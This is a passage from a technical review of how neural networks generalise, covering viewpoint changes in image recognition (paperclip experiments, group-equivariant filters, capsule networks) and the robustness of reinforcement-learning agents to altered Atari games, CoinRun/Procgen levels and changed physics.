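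None of the theories fitted all the results. With one or two training views per paperclip, networks behaved as 2D matching predicts, with accuracy peaking around each training view. With three or more evenly spaced views, they were far more accurate between the views than these peaks could explain. But even networks trained on 12 views around the vertical axis did not generalise to rotations about a different axis, which rules out full 3D recognition.

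Linear combination came closest, but it predicts success beyond the training views as well as between them. When all the training views were within 30° of the front, networks failed outside that range, even with 21 views. Whether a view lay between training views also mattered, independently of its distance from them. After training at −15° and 15°, a network did better at 0° than at 30°, although both are 15° from the nearest training view.

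Training on more paperclips reduced the failure beyond the training range. With training views at −60°, 0° and 60°, accuracy on the far side of the paperclip, from 100° to 260°, improved greatly as the number of different paperclips rose from 10 to 10,000. Since no paperclip had appeared from that side in training, the networks must have learned something general about how images of paperclips change with rotation. The improvement was limited to rotation about the training axis. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same overall pattern with untextured chairs and with two other architectures, one of them a vision transformer.

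These results count against the guess that hidden parts are the main obstacle, because a paperclip has hardly any. Flat rotations were the easiest kind in Cooper and colleagues' aeroplane experiments, but for the paperclips they were slightly harder than rotations about the other untrained axis. The likely reason is that some aeroplanes had appeared in every orientation during training, including flat rotations, while the paperclips had turned only about the vertical axis. When Siddiqui and colleagues added random flat rotations to the training images, accuracy improved for flat rotations and stayed the same for the axis that was still untrained. Networks apparently have to learn even flat rotation from examples, but those examples can be of other objects.

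### Reading off values instead of names

Schott and colleagues gave networks a different task, which was to estimate the quantities that produced an image, such as an object's size, position and angle. They trained over 2,000 networks using 17 methods and tested them on three kinds of split:

- *Composition.* Train on small hearts and large squares, test on large hearts and small squares.
- *Interpolation.* Train on small and large hearts, test on medium ones.
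- *Extrapolation.* Train on small and medium hearts, test on large ones.

They scored each estimate with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values. A perfect network scores 1, and one that always predicts the average of the true values scores 0.

On photographs of objects held by a robot, the most realistic of the four datasets, scores dropped sharply on all three splits. This happened with every architecture, and also with networks that had first trained on ImageNet. On simple drawings of a coloured object in a room, networks largely succeeded at composition and interpolation and failed only at extrapolation. Schott and colleagues suggest that these drawings are easier because most of the quantities are colours, and the wall, floor and object are always in roughly the same place.

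The composition results look worse than those of Madan and colleagues, whose networks improved a great deal on new pairings. One difference is that Madan and colleagues held out single cells spread evenly over the grid, while Schott and colleagues held out a whole corner of it and trained on only about 30% of the images.

When networks had to extrapolate, their estimates drifted back towards the training average. Schott and colleagues measured this as

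r = |estimate − average| / |true value − average|

If the average position in training is 12 and the object is at 30, an estimate of 21 gives r = (21 − 12)/(30 − 12) = 0.5. Nearly all the values of r were below 1. When only one quantity was outside its training range, estimates of the others were about as good as usual on average, although they varied more.

### Building rotation into the filters

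Engineers can design a network to handle rotation instead of teaching it with examples. Taco Cohen and Max Welling did this in 2016 for rotations in the image plane, using *group-equivariant* convolution, which handles rotations the way ordinary convolution handles shifts. The network applies each filter it learns in several orientations.

A two-by-two-pixel filter with +1 in the left column and −1 in the right responds to patches that are bright on the left. Rotating it clockwise in steps of 90° gives three more filters, which respond to brightness at the top, right and bottom. The table shows how all four respond to a patch with 1s on the left and 0s on the right, and to the same patch rotated 90° clockwise.

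| Filter responds to brightness | Original patch | Turned patch |
|---|---|---|
| On the left | 2 | 0 |
| At the top | 0 | 2 |
| On the right | −2 | 0 |
| At the bottom | 0 | −2 |

Turning the patch by 90° moves every response one place down the list, with the last one going to the top. For a whole image, the four response maps shift in the same way, and each map also turns by 90°. Later layers use filters that cover all four maps and turn in step with them, so the same pattern holds throughout the network. Taking the largest value over all four maps and all positions at the end gives the same answer for all four orientations of the image. This result is exact for quarter turns but only approximate for a 45° turn, which moves pixels to places between grid points.

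The general condition for equivariance, as Konstantinou, Leontidis and colleagues (2025) give it in *EquiCaps*, is

f(ρ_X(g) · x) = ρ_Y(g) · f(x)

Here g is a transformation such as a quarter turn, ρ_X(g) is what it does to the image x, and ρ_Y(g) is what it does to the network's output. In the example, ρ_Y(g) turns the maps and moves them down the list. If ρ_Y(g) changes nothing, the condition is invariance.

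Rotation in depth does not fit this condition, because no ρ_X(g) can work from the picture alone. Two chairs can look identical from the front and different from behind, so no rule could turn the front view into the correct back view for both. Schott and colleagues point out this difficulty for their robot photographs, and a rotation-equivariant CNN was among the networks that did badly on their splits. The problem does not arise if the input is itself three-dimensional, such as a list of the coordinates of a molecule's atoms.

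For ordinary pictures, later researchers turned the condition into a training goal. They give a network two views of the same 3D object and the rotation between them, and train its internal features to change in a way that matches the rotation. Konstantinou and colleagues do this with capsules.

### Capsules

A capsule is a group of neurons that together describe one object or part. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), each capsule is represented by a vector whose length is the probability that the object or part is present. In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018), each capsule instead has a separate number for that probability, its *activation*, and a 4-by-4 *pose matrix* M, which is meant to describe how the object or part is placed relative to the camera.

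A change of viewpoint affects pixels in complicated ways, but it multiplies the true pose of every part by the same matrix. The relation between a part and the whole, such as a wheel and its truck, stays the same. Capsule networks try to exploit this by having the parts vote on the pose of the whole:

1. Each capsule i in one layer computes a vote for the pose of each capsule j in the next layer, V_ij = M_i × W_ij. Training sets the matrix W_ij, which is meant to describe how part i fits into whole j.
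2. At first, each lower capsule divides its influence equally among the higher ones.
3. Each higher capsule takes the weighted average of its votes as its pose. Its activation is high if many votes form a tight cluster.
4. Each lower capsule shifts its influence towards active higher capsules whose pose is close to its vote.
5. The network repeats steps 3 and 4, normally for three rounds in total.

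This procedure is called *routing by agreement*. As a simplified example, suppose a pose is a single angle. A wheel, a cab and a load bed vote 29°, 30° and 31° for the truck capsule, but 30°, 110° and 250° for the aeroplane capsule. The truck votes agree, so the truck capsule becomes active and the parts shift their influence to it. If the camera moves round by 40°, the truck votes become 69°, 70° and 71°, which agree just as closely. With matrices, a change of viewpoint T turns each vote M_i × W_ij into T × M_i × W_ij, so all the votes change in the same way.

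This reasoning assumes that the matrices really do represent poses. The training labels only name the object, so nothing forces them to.

Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on smallNORB, a set of grey photographs of 50 toys in five classes (aeroplanes, cars, trucks, people and animals). Half the toys are for training and half for testing. The photographs show each toy from 18 directions around it (*azimuths*), spaced 20° apart, and from nine heights (*elevations*). In one experiment they trained on azimuths of 300°, 320°, 340°, 0°, 20° and 40° and tested on those from 60° to 280°. In another they trained on the three lowest elevations and tested on the other six. The capsule network was better than an ordinary CNN even on familiar views, so they stopped its training when it matched the CNN on those views. The figures are error rates in percent.

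| Test views | CNN | Capsules |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar azimuths | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| New azimuths | 20.0 | 13.5 |
| Familiar elevations | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| New elevations | 17.8 | 12.3 |

Capsules made about 30% fewer errors than the CNN on new views. But their error rate more than tripled from familiar to new azimuths, so the pose matrices only partly captured the effect of viewpoint.

Other programmers had trouble reproducing the results. A small version of the original network was 97.8% accurate on the standard smallNORB test. *Avoiding Implementation Pitfalls of "Matrix Capsules with EM Routing"* (2019) describes a reimplementation that reached 95.4%. Its code page, *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, lists three other reimplementations whose best scores were between 89.5% and 91.8%.

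Later versions changed the routing. *Capsule Routing via Variational Bayes* (2019) reports better results on the new viewpoints than the original method. *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (2021) reports accuracies of 86.9% on new azimuths and 86.6% on new elevations. The original method's error rates, published three years earlier, correspond to accuracies of 86.5% and 87.7%, so the 2021 results are hardly different.

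Hinton and colleagues had planned to move on to ImageNet. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) conclude that capsule networks most likely cannot scale beyond toy problems. They found that the networks do not form the intended hierarchy, in which each part belongs to a particular whole, and that the training signal fades on its way back through the layers, leaving many capsules unused. These findings concerned the original 2017 design, but in *Vanishing Activations*, Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2023) found the same problems in a range of leading successors.

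Capsules are still used as a component. The 2025 system of Konstantinou and colleagues adds a small capsule layer on top of an ordinary ResNet-18. The system trains on pairs of views of the same 3D model. It multiplies the pose matrices from the first view by the known rotation between the two views, and is trained to bring the result closer to the pose matrices from the second view. After training, Konstantinou and colleagues measured how well the ResNet-18 features could be used to name the object and predict rotations. They also made a harder dataset in which objects change position as well as orientation. AugSelf and SIE are earlier methods without capsules.

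| Method | Naming accuracy (%) | Rotation, R² | Rotation on the harder dataset, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained directly on each task | 86.5 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| AugSelf (with SimCLR) | 87.4 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| SIE | 82.9 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| EquiCaps | 83.2 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

EquiCaps is the best at rotation, but only by a small margin over AugSelf, which is better at naming objects. AugSelf only adds the task of predicting how two views differ, so capsules do not seem essential for learning about pose. The test does not hold out a range of angles, so it also doesn't show whether capsules help with unseen viewpoints.

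Two papers use capsules for other purposes. *One-Shot Identification with Different Neural Network Approaches* (2026) applies them to recognising something from a single example, and *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) combines many small capsule networks because they work well on small datasets.

### Recognition with a 3D model

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that networks could make better use of their training data if they reconstructed an object's 3D shape before recognising it. Some systems do part of this by starting from a 3D model. NeMo, which Angtian Wang, Adam Kortylewski and Alan Yuille published in 2021, represents a category such as "car" by a coarse 3D mesh with a learned list of features at each corner. A convolutional network computes the same kind of features for each part of a photograph. NeMo then searches for the pose in which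 the mesh's features, projected onto the photograph, best match the features computed from it.

This resembles the full 3D recognition that the paperclip networks failed to show. The program rotates the mesh using exact geometry, so it can try an unfamiliar pose in the same way as any other. But the features still come from a trained network, and they have to remain recognisable from the new angle. The method also needs a mesh for every category and training photographs with known poses, and searching for a pose takes more computation than a single pass through a classifier.

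More recent work tries to do without a ready-made mesh. In 2025, Thomas O'Connell and colleagues used light field networks to approximate people's judgements about 3D shape. These networks predict the colour along any line of sight through a scene, so they can produce views from new positions. Cooper and colleagues list both NeMo and light field networks among the attempts to improve recognition in new orientations. Large general-purpose image models such as DINOv3 rely on broad training rather than capsules or 3D meshes.

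## Atari games with small changes

An agent playing a game chooses thousands of actions in a row, and each one affects the next screen. An early mistake can therefore lead it into situations it never encountered in training, whereas an image classifier that misreads one picture can still get the next one right. Researchers have studied this mainly with Atari games. They train an agent on the standard version of a game until it plays well, then score it on an altered version without further training (a *zero-shot* test).

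### Breakout with a new layout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball into rows of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) changed the layout of the game but not its physics. They moved the paddle up a few pixels, put a wall in the middle of the screen, or replaced the bricks with a small group that reappeared somewhere else after each hit. A fourth version had no bricks, and the player had to keep three balls in play.

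They compared A3C, which learns directly which action to choose, with their own system, which learns how the game works and then plans. A Schema Network does this in three steps:

1. It receives each screen as a list of parts, with a position and a label for each. The labels cover 21 parts of a brick, 30 parts of the paddle, the wall and the ball.
2. From recorded play, it learns rules called *schemas*, which predict a part's next state from its present surroundings and the chosen action. A rule might be that a ball moving down next to the paddle will move up.
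3. To play, it looks for the soonest reward that the rules make possible and works backwards to the actions that lead there.

A schema applies only if all its conditions hold, but any one schema is enough to cause a change:

schema = condition₁ AND condition₂ AND …

next state = schema₁ OR schema₂ OR … OR "nothing changes"

None of these rules depends on the paddle's height on the screen, so they still hold when the paddle moves. The table shows average scores per game. The player loses points for missing a ball.

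| Agent | Paddle moved up | Wall in the middle | Moving target | Juggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, picture only | 0.6 | 9.6 | 6.8 | −39.4 |
| A3C, picture and object labels | 11.1 | 8.0 | 6.9 | −17.5 |
| Schema Network | 41.4 | 35.2 | 21.4 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on standard Breakout, so moving the paddle did not lower its score. But it did not have to interpret images, because Kansky and colleagues assumed a separate vision system would supply the list of parts. To make the comparison fairer, they gave one version of A3C an extra 34 input layers marking the shapes on the screen and the parts of the paddle. This helped with the moved paddle and juggling, but not with the other two layouts.

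A more serious weakness of the comparison is that A3C trained on only 200,000 frames, whereas other researchers needed 43 million to reach a score of 300. Kansky and colleagues also do not report A3C's score on standard Breakout, so their results cannot show how much its score fell when the layout changed.

Another of their tests is less open to this objection, because both systems trained until they stopped improving. In training, the bricks were placed at random, and hitting one earned a point if it was one of six colours and lost a point if it was one of two others. In the test, all the bricks that earned points were on one side. The Schema Network aimed for that side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C did not aim for either side in particular and averaged −3.8, or 1.6 when it was given the object labels.

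### Breakout with a new background

Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, tested a fully trained A3C agent that could score over 400 in Breakout. They drew extra shapes on the screen without changing the layout or physics: a rectangle the size of a brick, a square that moved occasionally, green lines, or diagonals on the left side. The agent's score fell to between 0 and 3.

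The usual remedy is *fine-tuning*, which means continuing to train the network on the new version. Gamrian and Goldberg tried several forms of it, such as freezing some layers or resetting others to random values. At best, fine-tuning took as long as training a new network from scratch. With the added rectangle, fine-tuned networks struggled to pass 200 points, while new ones reliably passed 300 in the same number of frames.

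They had more success when they left the agent alone and changed its input. They trained a second network, G, to redraw each screen t of the new version as a screen of the original game, and the agent then chose its action from G(t). No one had matching pairs of screens to train on, so they used a technique that needs only a pile of images from each version. It trains G together with a network H that translates in the opposite direction, and requires that a round trip change nothing:

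H(G(t)) = t

Two further networks learn to tell real screens from translated ones, and the translator learns to produce screens that they mistake for real ones. With the translator converting its input, the agent scored between 300 and 362 on all four variants. The translator needed 100,000 frames from each new version, compared with 43 million to train the agent. It sometimes left out the ball or smudged the bricks, but evidently not often enough to matter. The scores may be somewhat inflated, since Gamrian and Goldberg saved the translator at many points during training and kept the version with which the agent scored best.

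Translation worked less well on Road Fighter, a driving game in which each level has different scenery and a road of different width. An agent that scored over 10,000 on the first level scored 0 on each of the other three. With translation, it scored 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. The translator tended to draw cars of every colour in red, so the agent avoided bonus cars worth 1,000 points, which are marked by their colour. Gamrian and Goldberg then used recordings of this mediocre play to start training a new agent on each level. The new agents passed 10,000 points using 12% to 39% of the frames required to train from scratch.

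### New positions and game modes

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) changed the game's state, whereas Gamrian and Goldberg had added shapes that played no role in the game. They rebuilt the Atari game Amidar in a version that let them alter one thing at a time. In Amidar, the player walks along the lines of a grid, scores for each segment completed, and has to avoid five enemies.

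They divide a game's possible states into three groups: those that occur when the agent plays in its usual way, those that occur only if somebody plays differently, and those that obey the rules but can never arise from the game's fixed starting position, such as a board that begins with one segment already filled in. They call good play in these groups *repetition*, *interpolation* and *extrapolation*, respectively. The ordinary test of an agent, in the game it trained on, measures only repetition.

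An advanced version of DQN extrapolated poorly. Filling in a single segment, which brings the player closer to finishing the level, could cut its score to about a tenth. When Witty and colleagues filled in a few segments or started the player somewhere else, the agent mostly stood still and often died without completing any segment. It also overestimated how many more points it would score from unfamiliar states, so its predictions did not indicate that it would fail.

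To check that the altered games were playable, Witty and colleagues trained separate agents on each alteration. These agents reached 77% of the normal score with segments filled in and 90% with random starting positions. But an agent trained on the version with fewer enemies reached only 14%, and the researchers don't explain why.

Many Atari cartridges came with extra modes that the games' designers made to entertain people, so these variants could not have been chosen to make an agent fail. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames and tested it on nine other modes.

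They also tried two standard remedies for overfitting. *Dropout* switches off random units during training, so that the network cannot depend on a few of them. A *weight penalty* adds (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights) to the loss, which discourages large weights. The table compares the scores with those of a new DQN trained on the altered mode for the same number of frames.

| Altered mode | Trained on default mode | The same, with dropout and weight penalty | Trained on altered mode |
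|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 31 | 68 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and moving up while avoiding the cars works in every mode. DQN scored 31.4 in the default mode but only about half that when some cars changed speed. Scores in the two modes with heavier traffic rose early in training, then fell as the agent specialised in the default mode, a typical sign of overfitting.

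The remedies helped in most modes, but less than it appears from the second row. Repeating one joystick action for the whole game scores 5.0 in that mode, so the improved agent had learned little more than to repeat one action.

Dropout and the weight penalty were more useful as preparation for fine-tuning. Networks first trained with them scored 25.4 after another 50 million frames on the mode with faster traffic, compared with 22.5 for fine-tuned networks first trained without them and 7.5 for new networks trained for 100 million frames. Fine-tuning helped here but failed for Gamrian and Goldberg, who used A3C instead of DQN and tested a different kind of change. Neither study shows which difference matters.

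### Making the games easier

Faster cars and hidden bricks make a game harder for anyone, so an agent may score lower without having learned the wrong thing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making most of their changes neutral or helpful to the player. If people do at least as well on the altered game as on the original, added difficulty cannot explain why an agent does worse.

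The source code of the Atari games is not public, so Blüml and colleagues changed the games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. If one memory cell holds a car's position, writing the old value back at every step stops the car. Their collection, HackAtari, contains over 200 variants of more than 33 games. The main experiment used 32 variants of 17 games and six kinds of agent, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA. PPO is a common method that, like A3C, adjusts the choice of action directly, and IMPALA is a related method designed for training on many machines at once. Nearly all the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, about 39 days of continuous play at normal speed.

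For comparison, people recruited online each played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played one variant for 15 minutes. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions.

The table shows typical scores on the original game and then on the variant. In Pong and Boxing, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's.

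| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player's figure is red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
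| Frostbite: ice floes stand still in line | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues first subtract the score that random play would get, then compute

change = (score on variant − score on original) / |score on original|

By this measure, people improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the variant added police cars, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. IMPALA was the most robust of the six agents, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. One of these was Bowling, where its raw score rose from 45 to 62 but was still below the score of about 90 that random play gets on that variant.

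IMPALA's relative robustness is hard to explain. The main text says it used a more complex network than the others, but the appendix describes a network of the same type for PPO. Blüml and colleagues suggest that how IMPALA collects and learns from experience may have helped, but they did not test this.

The human result of "13 of 15" is weaker than it sounds. Everyone played the original before the variant, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. A sample instruction page in the appendix also says that all cars have stopped, although the consent form describes the changes as unknown. If participants saw such descriptions, they had information that no agent received. Some of the gains are also meaningless. In Boxing, people improved by about 53% but scored worse than random play on both the original and the variant.

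On six games, however, people's improvement is too large to be chance, as the 95% confidence intervals for their two scores do not overlap. In four of these, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest, all the agents that worked from the ordinary picture lost at least three quarters of their points, except IMPALA in Freeway. A little practice is unlikely to explain why people scored five times as much in Kangaroo and River Raid. The argument from simplification holds for these games.

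Most of the agents played far better than the participants on the original games, and they still played better in Space Invaders after the shields had moved. The comparison therefore does not show that beginners generally play better than the agents.

### Following the other paddle in Pong

In most of these games, nobody knows what the agent relies on instead of the intended cue. Pong is the best-understood exception. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer's paddle is programmed to move up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height.

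*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) introduced SCoBots, agents that choose actions based on named properties of objects, such as distances and speeds, so that people can read their reasoning. The paper extracted the decision rules of a SCoBot that had learned Pong and found that it moved its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle, a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. The opponent's paddle was probably the more reliable signal because the ball flickers on an Atari screen.

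Ordinary deep agents have no readable rules, so a common way to inspect them is to compute which areas of the screen affect their decisions most. According to Blüml and colleagues, a PPO agent playing Pong, too, was using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was. This method can hide that, because the areas it highlights include the ball and both paddles, which makes it look as if the agent were tracking everything that matters.

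They tested this with a variant called LazyEnemy. One memory cell holds the ball's horizontal speed. While this value shows that the ball is moving towards the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the agent hits the ball back. This gives the opponent no advantage, since it doesn't need to move while the ball is travelling away, but its paddle no longer shows where the ball is.

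| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN (a recent variant of DQN) | 19 | −18 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15 | −12 |

The worst possible score is −21. DQN went from winning nearly every point to losing most of them, and its score fell by 86% after subtracting the score of random play. IMPALA's fell by only 10%, so it evidently depended less on the opponent's paddle.

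The collapse alone doesn't prove that DQN was following the opponent's paddle. A motionless opponent is also unfamiliar, which could itself have caused the failure. In Breakout, a harmless rectangle was enough to ruin an agent's play. The SCoBot's readable rules are more direct evidence, and the deep agents' results are what we would expect if they had learned something similar.

### Changed appearance and changed play

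The HackAtari variants include changes to a game's appearance and changes to how it works, and only the second kind can make the old way of playing wrong. Object-centred agents help to separate the two. A separate program first converts the screen into either simplified images showing where each object is or a list of object positions and sizes, and the agent's network works from those. Blüml and colleagues tested six such agents, all trained with PPO. When the player's figure in Boxing turned red, each kept at least 85% of its score, while a PPO agent working from the ordinary picture lost its entire score. In River Raid, new colours cut the ordinary PPO agent's score from 16,186 points to 368, but two of the object-centred agents kept over 95% of their scores. One object-centred agent still lost more than half its Breakout score when the paddle and ball changed colour.

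When the gameplay itself changed, the object-centred agents did not consistently outperform ordinary PPO. All six scored 0 in Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts. When the two boxers swapped starting positions, two of the six agents fell from about 95 points to below −50, while ordinary PPO still scored 57. In Pong with the motionless opponent, however, the same two agents scored 12, compared with −15 for ordinary PPO.

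SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance, at about 20%, and dropped by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. However, they started from lower scores in some games. In unmodified Breakout, the two agents that worked from lists of object properties, one of which was a SCoBot, scored 38 and 21, compared with 391 for ordinary PPO.

Different changes to gameplay also cause different kinds of failure. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother trying to reach her child at the top of the screen, but punching monkeys also earns points. Blüml and colleagues treat the agents' preference for fighting over rescuing the child as a sign that they learned the wrong goal. But the only goal the agents were given was to score points, and fighting was a sensible way to do that until the monkeys disappeared.

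Freeway is a clearer failure, because crossing the road earns the same point whether or not the cars move. The agents may have learned to wait until the car in front has passed, which never happens if the car is standing still. This guess fits PPO's scores, which were only 8 when the cars stopped where they were but 39 when they stopped at the edge of the screen, presumably out of the way.

### Training on one fixed game

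One might object that all these agents did what they were trained to do. Training rewarded points in one fixed game, where the paddle was never red and the opponent never stood still. Nothing in that training favours an agent that follows the ball over one that follows the opponent's paddle, and Zhao's argument about unseen regions applies to both.

In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) trained a driving agent in a simulated town where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They used an image generator to search for scenes in which the agent expected the lowest future reward. The scenes contained other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. When they added pedestrians who walked into the road looking at their phones, the agent, which had had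 no opportunity to learn that hitting people was bad, ran them over.

More varied experience helps, as it should if the objection is right. Witty and colleagues began each training game of Amidar with 50 random moves, so the agent had to play from many different positions. This nearly doubled its score on the altered boards. It helped more than shorter training or smaller networks did, but it did not make the agent reliable. The variation also has to be of the right kind. While the HackAtari agents trained, the game repeated their previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one. This made the positions more varied, but it never changed a colour or stopped a car.

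Lack of variety in training does not explain every failure. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface regularly for air. Rupprecht and colleagues found that their agent had never learned this, even though it had trained on the game, and that it died of suffocation more often than from collisions.

The comparison with people is also uneven. The participants in the HackAtari study had also seen only one version of their game, for half an hour at most, but they already had a lifetime's experience of objects, obstacles and other games. Schema Networks coped with new layouts after training on a single version of Breakout because Kansky and colleagues had built in the assumption that the world consists of objects obeying local rules. Ordinary deep agents had neither this built-in assumption nor the participants' prior experience.

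The objection therefore explains most of the failures, but it also undermines a common reading of high scores as evidence of generalisation. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues described the agent's task as building representations of its surroundings and using them to apply past experience to new situations. A high score in one unchanging game is no evidence that an agent can apply its experience to new situations. To find out whether deep agents can learn to do so, researchers have to vary the game during training, as Procgen does by generating new levels automatically.

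## Game levels and visuals varied during training

The main remedy for poor generalisation in reinforcement learning is to vary the levels, physics or graphics during training, so that the agent has to learn what stays the same. How well this works depends on whether the things varied in training are the ones that change after training.

### How many levels an agent needs

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the far left and earns a single reward for reaching a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt. A program generates each level from a number called a *seed*, picking one of three difficulties at random. The difficulty influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always produces the same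 level, and there are over four billion seeds, so researchers can train an agent on exactly 500 levels and test it on others.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO on different numbers of levels, always for 256 million steps. They used the small three-layer CNN from DQN and the larger CNN from IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent reached the coin.

| Training levels | Small CNN, training levels | Small CNN, new levels | Larger CNN, training levels | Larger CNN, new levels |
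|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks had nearly mastered those levels but failed on a third of new ones. The larger network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring the performance gap between training and new levels below two percentage points, and the smaller one needed about 16,000. Other games required more levels; in a maze game, the gap was still 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes and disappeared only at 128,000.

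Dropout, weight penalties and data augmentation each narrowed the generalisation gap in CoinRun when the agent trained on 500 levels. Making some of its actions random during training helped more than any of these methods.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. Its generators also vary the artwork and where and when enemies appear. Agents needed up to 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In many of the games, adding levels eventually raised the score on the training levels too. The researchers attribute this to agents learning skills on easier levels that help them on harder ones. Larger networks learned faster and generalised better.

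In one experiment, Cobbe and colleagues imitated Atari by having agents play levels in a fixed order, moving on to the next after each success. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. The researchers then put the levels in random order, which showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

New levels in CoinRun and Procgen come from the same generator as the training levels, so they are in-distribution. A small gap between performance on training levels and on new ones shows that an agent has not merely memorised its levels, but it is little evidence of how the agent would cope with something the generator never produces.

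### Physics inside and outside the training range

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on both sides of that boundary. They used six simulated control tasks in which the agent receives positions and speeds instead of images. In CartPole, for example, it pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. Each task comes in three versions:

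- *Fixed.* The pole always has length 0.5.
- *Random.* Each attempt uses a new length between 0.25 and 0.75.
- *Extreme.* The length is always outside that range, either shorter or longer.

The pole's mass and the force of a push vary in the same way, so in the extreme version all three are outside the training range at once. Packer and colleagues call success in the random version after training on it *interpolation*. Their *extrapolation* score combines three success rates:

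extrapolation = ∛(a × b × c)

An agent trained on the fixed version has success rate a when tested on the random version and b when tested on the extreme version. An agent trained on the random version has success rate c when tested on the extreme version. The table shows average success rates over the six tasks, in percent, for networks without memory. A2C is closely related to A3C. EPOpt trains mainly on the worst 10% of attempts.

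| Method | Fixed version | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |

Ordinary agents trained on varied physics generalised fairly well to settings within the training range (interpolation) and less well to settings outside it (extrapolation). EPOpt improved PPO's generalisation on three tasks and worsened it on the other three, and agents trained with EPOpt and A2C mostly failed to learn. Averaging also obscures large differences between tasks. A2C scored 100% for interpolation and 94% for extrapolation on CartPole, while PPO scored 40% and 10% on Hopper, a one-legged robot that must hop forward.

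The direction of these drops is more informative than their size. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. Some extreme settings are also harder for any agent, such as a pole that is both long and light. Two of the three rates in the extrapolation score come from agents that never trained on varied physics, so the score only partly measures how well agents generalise after varied training.

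### Random crops and shifts

Not every game has a level generator, and an easier option is to alter the images the agent has already collected. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called RAD, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. RAD randomly alters each screen in a recent batch and trains the agent on the results. A random crop, for instance, cuts an 84-by-84-pixel square out of a 100-by-100 screen. All the frames in a stack get the same crop, because otherwise a stationary object would seem to move.

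On a simulated walking task, random cropping raised the agent's score after 500,000 steps from 42 to 918. The agent was trained and tested in the same environment, so this is a gain in learning speed. To measure generalisation, Laskin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of three Procgen games and tested them on new levels. In this table, *colour cutout* covers part of the screen with a randomly coloured patch, and *colour jitter* randomly changes the screen's colours.

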